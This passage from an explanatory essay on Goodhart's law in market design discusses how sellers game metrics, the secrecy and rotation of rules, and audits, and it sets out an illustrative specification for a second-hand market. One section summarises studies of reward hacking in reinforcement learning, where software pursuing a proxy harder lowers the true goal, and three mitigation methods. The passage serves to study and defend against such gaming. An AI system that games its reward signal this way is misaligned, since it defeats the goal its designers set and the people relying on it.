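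Using several measures doesn't help much if one action improves them all. For example, a single fake sale can raise a seller's volume, number of customers and average rating. More measures can also be harder to check. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on poverty programmes which found that additional indicators can make benefits less well targeted when the officials who apply them are corrupt.

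Many companies keep their rules secret and update them regularly. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, regular updating could perform poorly and sometimes never settled. Secrecy is also least effective against participants with the most data. JPMorgan learned to predict the grid software from its daily results, and a seller with 10,000 listings has more ways to experiment than a seller with ten.

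People have a reasonable claim to know the rules that affect their income, if only so that they can correct mistakes. European data protection law requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. If openness does as little harm as it did in Kenya, keeping the rule secret seems hard to justify. But nobody needs to know in advance which sales will be audited, so a designer can keep that secret while publishing the rule, the penalties and the share of sales she audits.

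Rotating measures are a compromise in which the designer publishes a list and draws one measure at random at the end of each month, so sellers know what might count but can't concentrate on one measure. This may be unfair to an honest seller who does badly on the measure drawn, though the luck should even out over a year.

### Limits on optimisation

A designer can also limit how hard her own software pursues a proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that as software pursued a proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments.

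Their remedy was to stop training early. The designer first estimates how much the proxy could differ from the true goal. Training stops when the proxy improves so little for each change in behaviour that the true goal might be getting worse. This prevented every fall in performance on the true goal, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the difference, stopping early may not help.

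Later methods keep training but penalise the software for moving away from behaviour that the designer already trusts. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have it prepare for the worst goal that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. If a new policy raises the proxy by p standard deviations, and d measures how far its behaviour is from the trusted policy's, the true goal improves by at least

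rp − √(1 − r²) × √(d − p²).

If r is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 and has a d of 2 improves the true goal by at least 0.2, while one that raises the proxy by 1.5 and has a d of 9 could worsen it by 0.36. In five test environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised distance. But the guarantee doesn't cover actions that the trusted policy never takes, which may well include new ways of gaming the proxy.

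Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, reduce gaming without tying the software to a trusted policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, their software predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't. It scores both predictions by its current estimate of the reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, the software did about as well as software trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data without any gaming, which a market designer would probably have to collect before announcing a reward.

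None of these methods fixes a bad proxy, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that weaker optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward signal reliable. The methods also restrain only the designer's own software, so sellers' agents can still optimise for the proxy without limit.

### A specification for a small market

The second-hand market could combine several of these defences. The numbers below are illustrative, and total gains is only one possible objective.

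| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Objective | Residents' total gains from trade, after fees |
| Constraints | No agent spends more than its principal has approved. Each verified resident has one account. Free-agent users gain at most $2.50 a month less than others on average. |
| Proxies | Sales without a return or complaint within 30 days, and buyers' ratings |
| Use of the proxies | Both affect the order of listings, with less weight than the latest data would support. The designer fixes the weights for a year, and nobody earns a bonus for either. |
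| Audits | Auditors contact both sides of a random 10% of sales. Sales improve a seller's position only after the audits finish. |
| Deposit | $20, which sellers can build up from their first sales |
| Sampling | The university interviews 100 random residents a month |

The deposit is based on the assumptions that a better position makes a fake sale worth up to $2 to a seller, and that auditors recognise every fake they check. If each audit costs $3, audits add 30 cents to the cost of a sale. With the interviews, measurement costs 55 cents per sale, or 2.75% of the price of a $20 item. Residents pay this through fees, which reduces the gains the designer is trying to increase.

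She should decide in advance what would make her change the rules. With 1,200 interviews a year, the average monthly gain could differ by chance by about $1.20 between two years. She commits to a review if successful sales rise by 10% or more while the average gain falls by more than $1.20, assuming the number of residents stays about the same.

The fall might have another cause, such as a recession. To check, she removes successful sales from the ranking in a random half of the town's neighbourhoods, has residents trade only within their own half, and continues the interviews in both halves. If gains recover more where she removed the proxy, she removes it everywhere.
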